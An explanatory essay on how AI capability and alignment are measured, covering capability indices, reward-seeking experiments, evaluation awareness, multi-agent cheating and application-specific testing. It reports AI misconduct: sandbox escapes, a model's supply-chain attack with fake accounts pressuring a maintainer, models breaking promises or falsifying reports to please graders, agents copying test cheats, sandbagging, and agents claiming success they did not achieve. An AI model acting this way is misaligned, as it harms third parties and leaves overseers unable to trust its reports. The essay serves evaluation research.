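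Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, so they separate models more sharply. Without an adjustment that pulls all the slopes toward zero, the figure was about 2. METR's tasks are similarly divided. The easiest quarter are mostly single actions, and most of the rest require many actions in a row. If a model's success at each action rises from 95% to 97%, its success at a chain of 20 independent actions rises from 36% to 54%. The same improvement looks much larger on the longer tasks, and the trend bends upward at about the point where models can already do the short ones.

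A model's time horizon can fall when its results improve. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes in the data lowers its 50% time horizon by about a quarter, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and drops below 50% at a shorter task length.

If Lewis is right, the ECI and the time horizon do not confirm each other, because they share a distortion. WeirdML would then show no acceleration because it is a single test with a gentle slope that didn't change in the middle of the period. Epoch AI's alternative explanation is that WeirdML gives models five attempts and no outside tools, a situation that developers have not trained them for. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change might not be visible.

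The acceleration could be real even though newer benchmarks have steeper slopes. The ECI estimates a slope for each benchmark to account for such differences, and those estimates may be correct. Older benchmarks may also have gentle slopes only because most of the models in the data score near the top of them. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. A shift toward reasoning tests would also have to be extreme to explain the whole acceleration. In the simple index above, even if models had gained nothing outside reasoning, raising the weight of reasoning from half to the whole would only double the rate of progress, and the measured rate slightly more than doubled.

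The evidence shows at most that models began to improve faster at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and training by trial and error works well. It doesn't support the broader claim that AI progress doubled. Epoch AI itself warns that the acceleration may be less general than the headline numbers suggest. To settle the question, researchers would need broad tests of other abilities that models from both 2023 and 2026 have taken without scoring close to 0% or 100%, and very few exist.

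### Slopes in decisions about risk

The size of a change in slope has become a safety question because AI may be speeding up its own development. Anthropic looks for this with an internal version of the ECI, which it has reported in its system cards (the documents that accompany new models) since Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to the web notes *Epoch AI*, the internal index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them unpublished, and its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. Outsiders can't easily check the index, and *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* had to rely on values read off a plot.

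Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores of its best models before some date and another to the scores of those after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. The result can depend heavily on the date chosen. In the system card for Mythos Preview, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the new trend began with Opus 4.5, a factor of 1.86. If it began with Opus 4.6, only two months before Mythos Preview, the rate rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. Over so short a period, a single strong model can produce almost any slope.

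More models have since made the estimate steadier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi reports figures from later system cards of at least 1.5 for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. METR published its own assessment in November 2026, after 11 weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data. METR found that scores on the internal index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Globaia says this figure was higher than Anthropic's mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

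METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It also concluded that AI probably caused most of the acceleration by October 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, but she did not describe this as METR's finding.

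The interval objection applies to such a ratio. Suppose an index rises by 10 points in one year and by 20 in the next. If every point represents the same amount of capability, whatever that amount is, progress became twice as fast. If points near the top of the scale represent half as much capability as those lower down, progress did not speed up. If they represent more capability than lower points, progress sped up by more than a factor of 2. The confidence interval does not account for these differences, because it only measures how precisely the data determine the slopes.

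METR relied on interviews, training records and other internal data as well as the index, but Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to check and said that publishing the causes of the speedup could help others go faster (full statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The public therefore sees mostly the part of the case that depends on the index.

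The main alternative, asking staff, has larger problems. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive, which is hard to reconcile with a doubling in the pace of progress unless something else slows the work. METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a small, coarse staff survey that was likely to produce poorly calibrated answers. The slope of an imperfect index is better evidence than staff estimates, but a company deciding whether to slow down should treat 1.9 as a sign of acceleration, not as a measurement of its size.

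#### When old scores change

Trends can also mislead because published ECI scores change. Between September and October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 164 to 166 and GPT-6 Astra from 166 to 169. Mantell and Stewart give no reason for the change, but Epoch AI warns that new results for other models can shift a model's score even if its own results stay the same. Claude Fable 5's score also rose, from 161 in June, as ProPakistani reported, to 162.5 in September.

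These shifts look as if the scale has stretched. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so if new data make the gap between those two look smaller, each point represents a smaller difference and every model above 150 moves up. A 16% stretch would raise a score of 164 to 166 and a score of 166 to 169, after rounding. It would not change the order of the models or the ratio between two slopes.

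The main danger is mixing old and new figures. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are level in the October figures, but someone who compared Astra's September score of 166 with Claude Opus 5.5's October score of 169 would see an advance of three points, or about 11 weeks of progress at 14 points a year.

### Pretraining loss

*Pretraining loss* is a measure of progress that needs no test questions. Before any other training, a language model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a large amount of text. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so perfect prediction gives a loss of zero. Researchers can calculate the loss on the same text for every model, so the measure doesn't change when benchmarks do.

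But a true zero does not make the loss a scale of capability. Lewis compares it to reaction time, which has a weak connection with intelligence in people. Someone who reacts twice as fast is not twice as clever. Even the claim that prediction is improving steadily depends on the unit. Researchers often convert the loss to *perplexity*, which is e<sup>loss</sup> and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between:

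| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Perplexity | 7.4 | 4.5 | 2.7 |

Across the three models, the loss falls by the same amount each time, while the perplexity falls by 2.9 and then by 1.8, so progress looks steady when measured by loss but slowing when measured by perplexity.

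## What do scores miss about alignment?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organization that tests advanced models, defines *alignment* as whether an AI model reliably acts as people intend, including respecting the limits they have set (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026).

One success is often enough to show that a model has a capability, such as writing a working compiler, but one case of good behavior establishes very little about alignment. Alignment depends on what the model tends to do, and why, in situations that no test contains. A model might follow every rule in a thousand short tests and break one in a week-long project where the rule prevents it from finishing.

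### Do safety scores measure capability?

When a company trains a larger model, most of its benchmark scores rise. If the safety scores rise too, the company can advertise the model as safer without doing any work on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined which benchmarks make this possible in *Safetywashing*.

One study calculated the first principal component of 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks. This component accounted for 71% of the variance, and the study used each model's value on it as a measure of general capability. It then calculated the rank correlation between general capability and the scores on each safety benchmark.

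Two of these benchmarks, MT-Bench and Arena, were common measures of alignment with human preferences. MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions graded by a language model, had a correlation of 0.79 with general capability. Arena's ratings, which come from its voters, had a correlation of 0.62. Ren and colleagues count anything below 0.40 as low. A typical capability benchmark would have a correlation of about 0.84 (the square root of 0.71), so MT-Bench measured general capability nearly as closely as a typical capability benchmark would.

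A benchmark whose scores correlate strongly with capability can still be useful, because users benefit if more capable models really do follow requests better. But the score doesn't show whether the company did anything for safety beyond making the model more capable. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since one that gave out points at random would have a correlation of about zero.

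The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Claude Sonnet 5 fits the pattern because, according to Anthropic's system card, it behaved better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures but worse than the more capable Opus and Mythos models. (Mythos is the version of Anthropic's strongest model with looser safeguards, for approved organizations.) Claude Mythos 5 fits less well, because Anthropic found it slightly less aligned than the earlier Mythos Preview.

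In one test, Anthropic puts models in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed-off computer environment, and records how often they use credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 did so in 21% of scenarios, while Sonnet 5.5, from a less capable line of models, did so in 5.1%.

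These tests may differ because a more capable model usually gives answers people prefer, but may also find more ways out of a sandbox. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which safety benchmarks would correlate with capability, and recommend that the makers of each new benchmark publish that correlation.

### Rare failures and serious failures

A model that breaks a rule in 0.1% of runs behaves well 99.9% of the time. But if people run it ten million times, it breaks the rule 10,000 times. How much this matters depends on three quantities:

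expected harm = number of runs × failure rate × average harm per failure

An alignment score usually estimates only the failure rate, which is hard to measure when failures are rare. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. A model that passes 1,800 such tests without a failure could therefore still fail 0.17% of the time, or about 17,000 times in ten million runs.

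Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports incidents in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (a completion is one output from the model). At a rate of exactly 0.01%, a test with 1,800 completions would have an 84% chance of showing no incidents, and ten million completions would contain about 1,000.

The average harm per unsanctioned action can vary even more than the rate of such actions. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a case in which a user asked Mythos Preview to rewrite some code but forgot to provide the tool for deleting files, so the model emptied the files instead. In July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people's programs rely on. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge into accepting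 it. A test that only counts unsanctioned actions would give these two incidents the same weight.

The attack happened during a UK AISI test in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access. In nine of the 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI says that no real-world harm resulted.

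Nine out of 43 is 21%, but a different denominator can give a very different impression. Anthropic had investigated four other incidents, in which Claude was told it had no internet access but a misconfiguration had connected it. To look for similar cases, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that contained signs of internet access. Claude found the same four incidents, a rate of 0.00004%, and nothing else as serious.

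The 43 runs all involved a hacking challenge with the usual cyber safeguards switched off, while most of the 9.2 million transcripts probably gave the model no reason to attack anyone. Neither percentage is therefore the rate at which Claude models do such things in general. Predicting what will happen in a new use requires knowing whether it is more like the runs or the transcripts.

Risk can also rise while the failure rate falls. According to Transformer, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date and the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic compared it to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a beginner but leads climbers to more dangerous places. If a new model breaks rules half as often as the old one, but each failure does ten times as much damage, the expected harm per run is five times as high even though the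 score has improved.

### The same behavior for different reasons

Suppose two employees submit accurate expense claims, one because she is honest and the other because he knows the company checks every receipt. Their records would differ only after the company stopped checking.

AI models can differ in the same way because of how companies train them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and an automatic *grader* scores the results. Training then makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

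Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate them by changing what a model believes about its grader:

1. Generate thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which describe a world where the grader prefers one thing and the developers prefer the opposite. For example, the grader might prefer single quotation marks in code and the developers double ones.
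2. Train a copy of the model on these documents.
3. Train another copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare their behavior.

If *R* is the share of a copy's programs that use single quotation marks, the measure is

gap = logit *R*(grader prefers single) − logit *R*(grader prefers double), where logit *R* = ln(*R* / (1 − *R*))

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The logit, the inverse of the logistic function, keeps the measure sensitive when a rate is close to 0% or 100%.

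The documents have to give the two parties conflicting preferences, because in early experiments that stated only one party's preference, models often inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. To check the final method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the developers. The method identified the right party in most cases, but the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader in three of four coding tests.

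They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader on matters of style, while the way they resolved conflicts between other parties changed much less.

The researchers also used documents about honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can complete its task only by using it. This is how often an early and a late version broke the promise:

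| Version of o3 | Grader rewards honesty, developers want the task done | Grader rewards finishing the task, developers want honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 24% | 40% | 0.7 |
| Late | 9% | 87% | 4.2 |

The late version looks better aligned in the column where the grader rewards honesty, but in the other column it broke its promise more than twice as often as the early version. If models expect an alignment test to reward honesty, the test may therefore give the best score to the model whose honesty depends most on being graded. The gap between the two conditions also widened in a second test, where the model had to falsify a report to succeed.

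These figures come from versions of o3 without safety training, so they do not describe the model OpenAI released. Most of the tests involved coding, and the rise in reward-seeking was weaker or uncertain in two of the four main coding tests. The effect of training also varied by model. Versions trained to cheat on tests sided with the grader more than the originals did, by 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b but only 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

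It is also hard to tell why Mythos 5 attacked real people in July. It might have believed they were part of the simulation, which would be a failure of judgment, or it might have attacked them whether or not they were real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people, so an honest mistake can't be the whole explanation.

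*Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* suggests another cause. Some of Claude's training tasks had faults that Claude could only get around by unintended means, so training may have accidentally rewarded that behavior. The three explanations call for different remedies, but a failure rate doesn't show which one applies.

### When a model suspects a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is or might be in a test. The usual worry is that a model will behave better when it suspects a test. In the July incident, however, Mythos 5 apparently took more liberties because it thought nothing was real. When a model recognizes a test, its score can therefore be too good or too bad.

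In Anthropic's sandbox test of more than 1,800 scenarios, Claude Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of cases, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Help Net Security also reports that the latest Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this suspicion makes their behavior in real use harder to predict.

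In a UK AISI test, a pre-release model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). A model can consider this possibility without acting on it. Anthropic has a stricter measure, described in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator examines the model's internal activity during each conversation in an audit, and a judge decides whether awareness of the test affected anything the model did.

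| Model | Used outside credentials or files in the sandbox test | Awareness shaped a choice in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

To see how much awareness could matter, suppose a model suspects a test in a share *s* of cases. If it misbehaves at rate *a* when it is suspicious and at rate *b* when it isn't, then

measured rate = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

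If suspicion makes no difference, *a* and *b* both equal the measured 3.1%. At the other extreme, the model never misbehaves when it is suspicious, so *a* is zero. In that case *b*, the rate of misbehavior when the model is not suspicious, would be 5.4% if *s*, the share of suspicious cases, were 43%, and 78% if *s* were 96%. These figures are only illustrations, because nobody has published *s* for the sandbox test itself.

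The extreme case is unlikely. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had almost the same level of awareness in the audit, but Mythos 5.1 broke out of the sandbox about six times as often. This suggests that something other than awareness caused most of the difference between those two, and the same may be true of the improvement in Mythos 5.2. Awareness affects a model's score only if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, and cheema criticizes Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about how awareness changes the model's behavior, or even in which direction.

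Awareness of being tested doesn't guarantee good behavior either. When Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, evaluated Meta's Muse Spark, the model named Apollo in its reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", or traps. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, it still took covert actions and sandbagged, which means deliberately doing worse than it could.

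Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, argues that we shouldn't expect to catch even a consistently misaligned model if it is good enough at noticing tests and hiding its aims. How much a good result should reassure anyone depends on how likely a misaligned model would be to get the same result. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and that an aligned model passes an audit 99% of the time:

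| Chance that a misaligned model passes | Chance that a model that passed is misaligned |
|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3% |
| 70% | 7.3% |
| 98% | 9.9% |

An alignment audit is useful if misaligned models usually fail it. If they pass nearly as often as aligned models, a pass barely changes the probability that the tested model is misaligned, however many scenarios the audit contains.

### What tests of a single agent miss

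Companies increasingly use teams of AI agents that read and build on each other's work, but most tests examine one agent at a time. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether agents that follow the rules when working alone also follow them when working with others.

Each agent got a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which was faulty, so a correct program would always fail it. The instructions prohibited workarounds. An agent could honestly submit a correct program that failed the test or report that the task was impossible. It could also dishonestly write a program that detected the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

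In the main experiments, which used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could see their teammates' submissions from the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted them. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The cheating rate for a single agent is a poor guide to what a team will do. If 16 agents each have a 7% chance of cheating, there is a 69% chance that at least one does. If the others all see that cheat accepted, an expected 94% of them will cheat in the next round, compared with 4% if no agent had cheated. The team's expected rate in that round is then about 66% (0.69 × 94% + 0.31 × 4%), more than nine times the rate for agents working alone.

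A single-agent test can even put models in the wrong order. In another experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats that agents could see:

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

gpt-4.1 cheated less often than gpt-5.6-terra when no cheat was visible, although the difference of about six agents out of 78 could be chance. After seeing one cheat accepted, gpt-4.1 cheated much more often. gpt-5.6-luna cheated far more in a team than alone, even without a cheat to copy, probably because agents in teams were told that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents were told the same thing, 30 of 68 cheated.

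An accepted cheat gives other agents both a method and a sign of approval, and both seem to matter. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, but most agents still copied the cheat.

The cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. On the first problem, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the cheat appeared, and 30% did three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how much cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

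Cheating also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Other Claude models may behave differently, since another 2026 study found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks with one faulty test. The percentages therefore can't predict how often real teams of agents will cheat, but they show that a low cheating rate for one agent need not carry over to a group.

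### What misbehavior rates are good for

A developer can find out that a new model is worse than the old one by running the same test on both, even without knowing the true rate of misbehavior in the world. When OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, it found that they had become less resistant to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It then adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. Zvi, who quotes this from OpenAI's November 2026 system card, considers the problem partly mitigated.

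According to the same system card, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. An average over all the tests would have hidden this. The system card for Mythos 5.1 also reports a decline in one area, honesty under pressure, compared with Anthropic's other recent models.

A score can also drop because the test is flawed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi notes that the newest Claude models scored lower on some measures of harmlessness, but suspects that the grading rubric often marked them down when they were right. Checking this requires reading the failed cases.

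Rates are also useful for comparing models if the gap is large enough. In 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5's rate of 39% is about 700 cases and Mythos 5.2's rate of 3.1% is about 56, so the improvement can't be luck. Opus 5.5's rate of 3.3% amounts to about four more cases than Mythos 5.2's, a difference that could easily be chance.

Comparing scores between model versions is less reliable when one version is more aware of being tested than another. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. If that made it behave better during tests, its behavior outside them could have worsened even though its scores stayed similar. The drop in jailbreak resistance is easier to trust, because a model trying to look good would have no reason to do worse on that test.

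## What can be reported beside or in place of one number?

Testers can restore the detail lost in aggregation by publishing the separate results behind a total score, but they need new evidence to learn what the proxy tests missed.

### Scores for separate subjects

The easiest alternative to a total is a score for each subject, since the results already exist. In Epoch AI's subject scores, GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics and Claude Fable 5.1 led in software engineering.

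Plain percentages by subject are harder to interpret. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues point out in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026) that a model that scores 70% on logic tests and 50% on tests of another ability isn't necessarily better at logic, because the logic questions may have been easier. Epoch AI's subject scores reduce this problem by adjusting for each benchmark's difficulty, but Epoch AI estimates that difficulty from the results of other models.

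A subject label also says little about which abilities the questions require. Zhou and colleagues give the scores of one small DeepSeek model on four benchmarks that people use to test reasoning:

| Benchmark | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% |
| GPQA | 59.1% |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% |

GPQA requires less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but the model did slightly worse on it because it also requires a lot of scientific knowledge. Averaging the four results into a "reasoning score" would mix different abilities at different levels of difficulty.

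### Rating questions by the abilities they demand

Zhou and colleagues propose rating every question for the abilities it demands, then describing each model on the same scales. They call their set of rated questions ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". There are 18 scales:

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| General abilities (11) | Attention, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, learning and abstraction, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one knows, understanding other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial and physical reasoning |
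| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences, everyday knowledge, formal sciences, natural sciences, social sciences and humanities |
| Other sources of difficulty (2) | How unusual the question is, how much time it takes |

The last two scales account for features that make a question easier or harder but have little to do with ability. A model may have memorized the answer to a common question, and ten simple additions are harder to get entirely right than one, although they require no better arithmetic. A separate rating measures how hard the answer is to guess.

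Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. In one story, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look may be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10<sup>*l*−1</sup> can answer a question at level *l*, which means one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5.

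GPT-4o assigned the levels, using a written description and three example questions for each. To check its ratings, five of the paper's co-authors rated 50 questions per scale and settled their larger disagreements through discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good. People outside the research team might interpret the descriptions differently.

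Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to examine the benchmarks themselves. They rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and set two requirements. A benchmark's questions had to cover a wide range of levels, with an average of at least 2, on the abilities it is meant to measure, and they had to average below 2 on everything else. No benchmark met both requirements. For example, a set of civil service exam questions is meant to test logical reasoning, but the questions varied more in how much knowledge of applied and social sciences they required. The researchers chose the cut-offs themselves, and a looser standard would let some benchmarks pass.

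### From rated questions to a profile

To measure one ability, the researchers group the questions by their level on that scale and calculate how often the model succeeds at each level. They leave out any question that has a higher level on another scale, since the model might fail it for a different reason. Then they fit a curve:

P(success) = σ(*a*(θ − *l*))

Here *l* is the level, *a* is how steeply success falls as the level rises, and θ is the model's ability, the level at which it succeeds half the time. For knowledge of natural sciences, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3.

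Adding harder questions to a test lowers a model's average score but doesn't necessarily change its estimated ability. Llama averaged 62% on the questions used to estimate its ability at 4.3. If the test contained 500 copies of every level-5 question, that average would fall below 40%, but Llama's success rate at each level and its estimated ability would stay the same.

A model's profile is calculated only from its own answers and the levels of the questions, so it doesn't depend on which other models the researchers tested. Factor analysis instead finds abilities from the differences between models. The ADeLe Team explains that an ability therefore doesn't appear as a factor if every model of a generation has it or none does. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the four-axis index are also fitted to many models at once, so new results for one model can change the scores of others.

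A profile still depends on who rates the questions. When a much smaller model rated them, agreement with the human raters fell from 0.86 to 0.74. The meaning of the levels is also less certain than Zhou and colleagues suggest. They designed the scales as ratio scales, on which level 4 is twice as demanding as level 2. But by their rule of thumb, 100 times fewer people can answer a level-4 question than a level-2 question. Whether that makes it twice as demanding is a matter of convention, and nobody has yet calibrated the levels on real populations.

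The researchers profiled 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Reasoning models were better at logic and quantities, as expected, but also at identifying relevant information and understanding other minds. An earlier version of the paper (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) advises caution about the last result because only about 300 questions tested understanding of other minds.

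### Predicting success on new questions

If the scales describe what makes questions hard, they should help predict which questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a small program for each model to estimate its chance of success from a question's ratings. They compared these programs with a language model trained to make the same prediction from the question's text.

The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a question the model gets right received a higher estimated chance of success than one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Using the model's average accuracy as the estimate for every question also gives 0.5, because the estimates are then all the same.

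| Questions to predict | Using the ratings | Using the text |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings were no better than the text on familiar tasks, but they held up better on unfamiliar ones. Training was also much faster once GPT-4o had rated the questions. The program took about four seconds per model on an ordinary laptop processor, while the language model took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

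Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, puts prediction accuracy on new tasks at about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. That figure appears to be the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which is not the share of correct predictions. On unfamiliar tasks, the AUROC was 0.85.

The prediction program uses each question's ratings and the model's past successes and failures, not the model's profile of 18 abilities, so its results are better evidence for the ratings than for the profiles. Its predictions for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1, also got worse on unfamiliar benchmarks. The AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o.

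Part of the reason is that version 1.0 has few very hard questions. o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, and the strongest models' abilities on some scales are above 5, where questions aren't given separate levels. Those values come from extending the curve, which the researchers force towards zero at an imaginary level 20. The models of late 2026 are far stronger than o1, so a useful profile of them would need harder questions and higher levels. The ADeLe Team has invited other researchers to help develop newer versions.

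The method is also limited by its questions, which contain only text. The researchers excluded tasks that require long answers or have several valid ones, because these are hard to grade automatically, but much office work consists of such tasks. A profile can show that a model reasons well at level 4, but not whether it would notice that a client's receipts are missing.

### Checking whether a ranking carries over

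Testers can keep the single score and also report how well it predicts results elsewhere, which psychologists call *predictive validity*. Patel and colleagues want to require it of leaderboards for AI agents, and they cite a competition with 149 teams as evidence that it is often missing. Teams could see their ranking on a public set of tasks, and the organizers then tested their agents on a hidden set.

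In the planning part of the competition, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.69 across 20 teams, so the public ranking was informative, although average scores were 11.3 points lower on the hidden tasks. In the execution part, the correlation was −0.13, but with only 13 teams the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45. That range is too wide to show that the public ranking was useless, but it also means that nobody had good evidence for relying on it.

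Patel and colleagues propose three tests of increasing difficulty:

- **Held-out tasks:** rank the agents on some of a benchmark's tasks and see whether the order is the same on the rest.
- **A different part of the benchmark:** rank the agents on cooling equipment, for instance, and check the order on hydraulic pumps.
- **Altered tasks:** reword the requests, rename the equipment or add irrelevant details.

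They would combine the results into one score:

score = α × average − β × variation in rank − γ × spread across tasks

The weights α, β and γ are still to be determined. An agent would lose points if its rank changed from test to test or if it did well on some tasks and badly on others. This score has the usual weakness of a total, because it would penalize an agent for uneven results even when a buyer needs only the tasks it does well.

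To their credit, Patel and colleagues list results that would refute their position, such as rank correlations of at least 0.85 on two or more of the three tests. Another of their conditions is too easy to meet. It requires the top ten agents under the new score and the top ten by average to have an overlap below 0.85, where overlap is the number of agents on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Lists that differ by a single agent already meet this condition, since their overlap is 9/11, or 0.82.

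All three tests reuse benchmark tasks, so a ranking could pass them and still be a poor guide to real use. A stronger check compares scores with later results at work. Epoch AI made this comparison possible for the ECI by testing models on its own tasks. This kind of check takes more work because someone has to collect results for enough models to calculate a meaningful correlation.

### Profiles built for one application

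A company can also test a model in the particular job it is meant for. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) describes how EPAM Systems, a software company, does this. The method starts with a shortlist that a team has already drawn up from public leaderboards. The team then runs each shortlisted model inside a small but complete version of the intended application.

Their first three applications were an agent that moves programs from an Oracle database to PostgreSQL, a chatbot that answers questions about documentation, and an agent that handles office requests by creating tickets, editing pages and sending emails. Each application has its own measures. The office agent's profile, for example, includes how often it claims success in runs where it changed nothing. That rate ranged from 0% to 55%, depending on the configuration.

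Results from one application may not apply to a similar one. Rewriting the instructions for a system that sorts users' requests raised its accuracy by 4.6 percentage points in one installation, lowered it by 3.4 in another and made no difference in a third. Grynets and colleagues therefore compare two results only if the data, the scoring and all other relevant settings were the same. If a model has no result for a measure, they list the result as missing instead of filling in a zero or an average.

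#### The agent that did nothing

Before trusting a measure, Grynets and colleagues calculate the score of an agent that does nothing. In the database project this is an empty translation, and for the chatbot it is an empty answer. If doing nothing scores as well as a real agent, they don't use the measure as a headline result:

score(doing nothing) + ε ≤ score(real agent), where ε is greater than 0

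They adopted this rule after an empty translation beat their database agent on every headline measure they had published until then. One measure compared the translated program's printed output with the original's output on Oracle. Of the first 20 pieces of code they selected for the comparison, 11 printed nothing in the original. An empty translation also prints nothing, and the formula gave two empty outputs a similarity of 1, so the empty translation got a perfect score on those 11.

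Another measure counted how often PostgreSQL accepted the translated code. But PostgreSQL accepts a function without checking everything its code refers to, so about 78% of the acceptances proved nothing. An agent trained to raise this score could have learned to hide its code inside functions.

The researchers compared 216 translated pieces with the behavior of a real Oracle database and found 108 demonstrably correct. These include pieces that fail exactly as the original does, since a faithful translation should reproduce those failures. The agent had accepted 114 pieces, of which 25 were wrong or impossible to verify.

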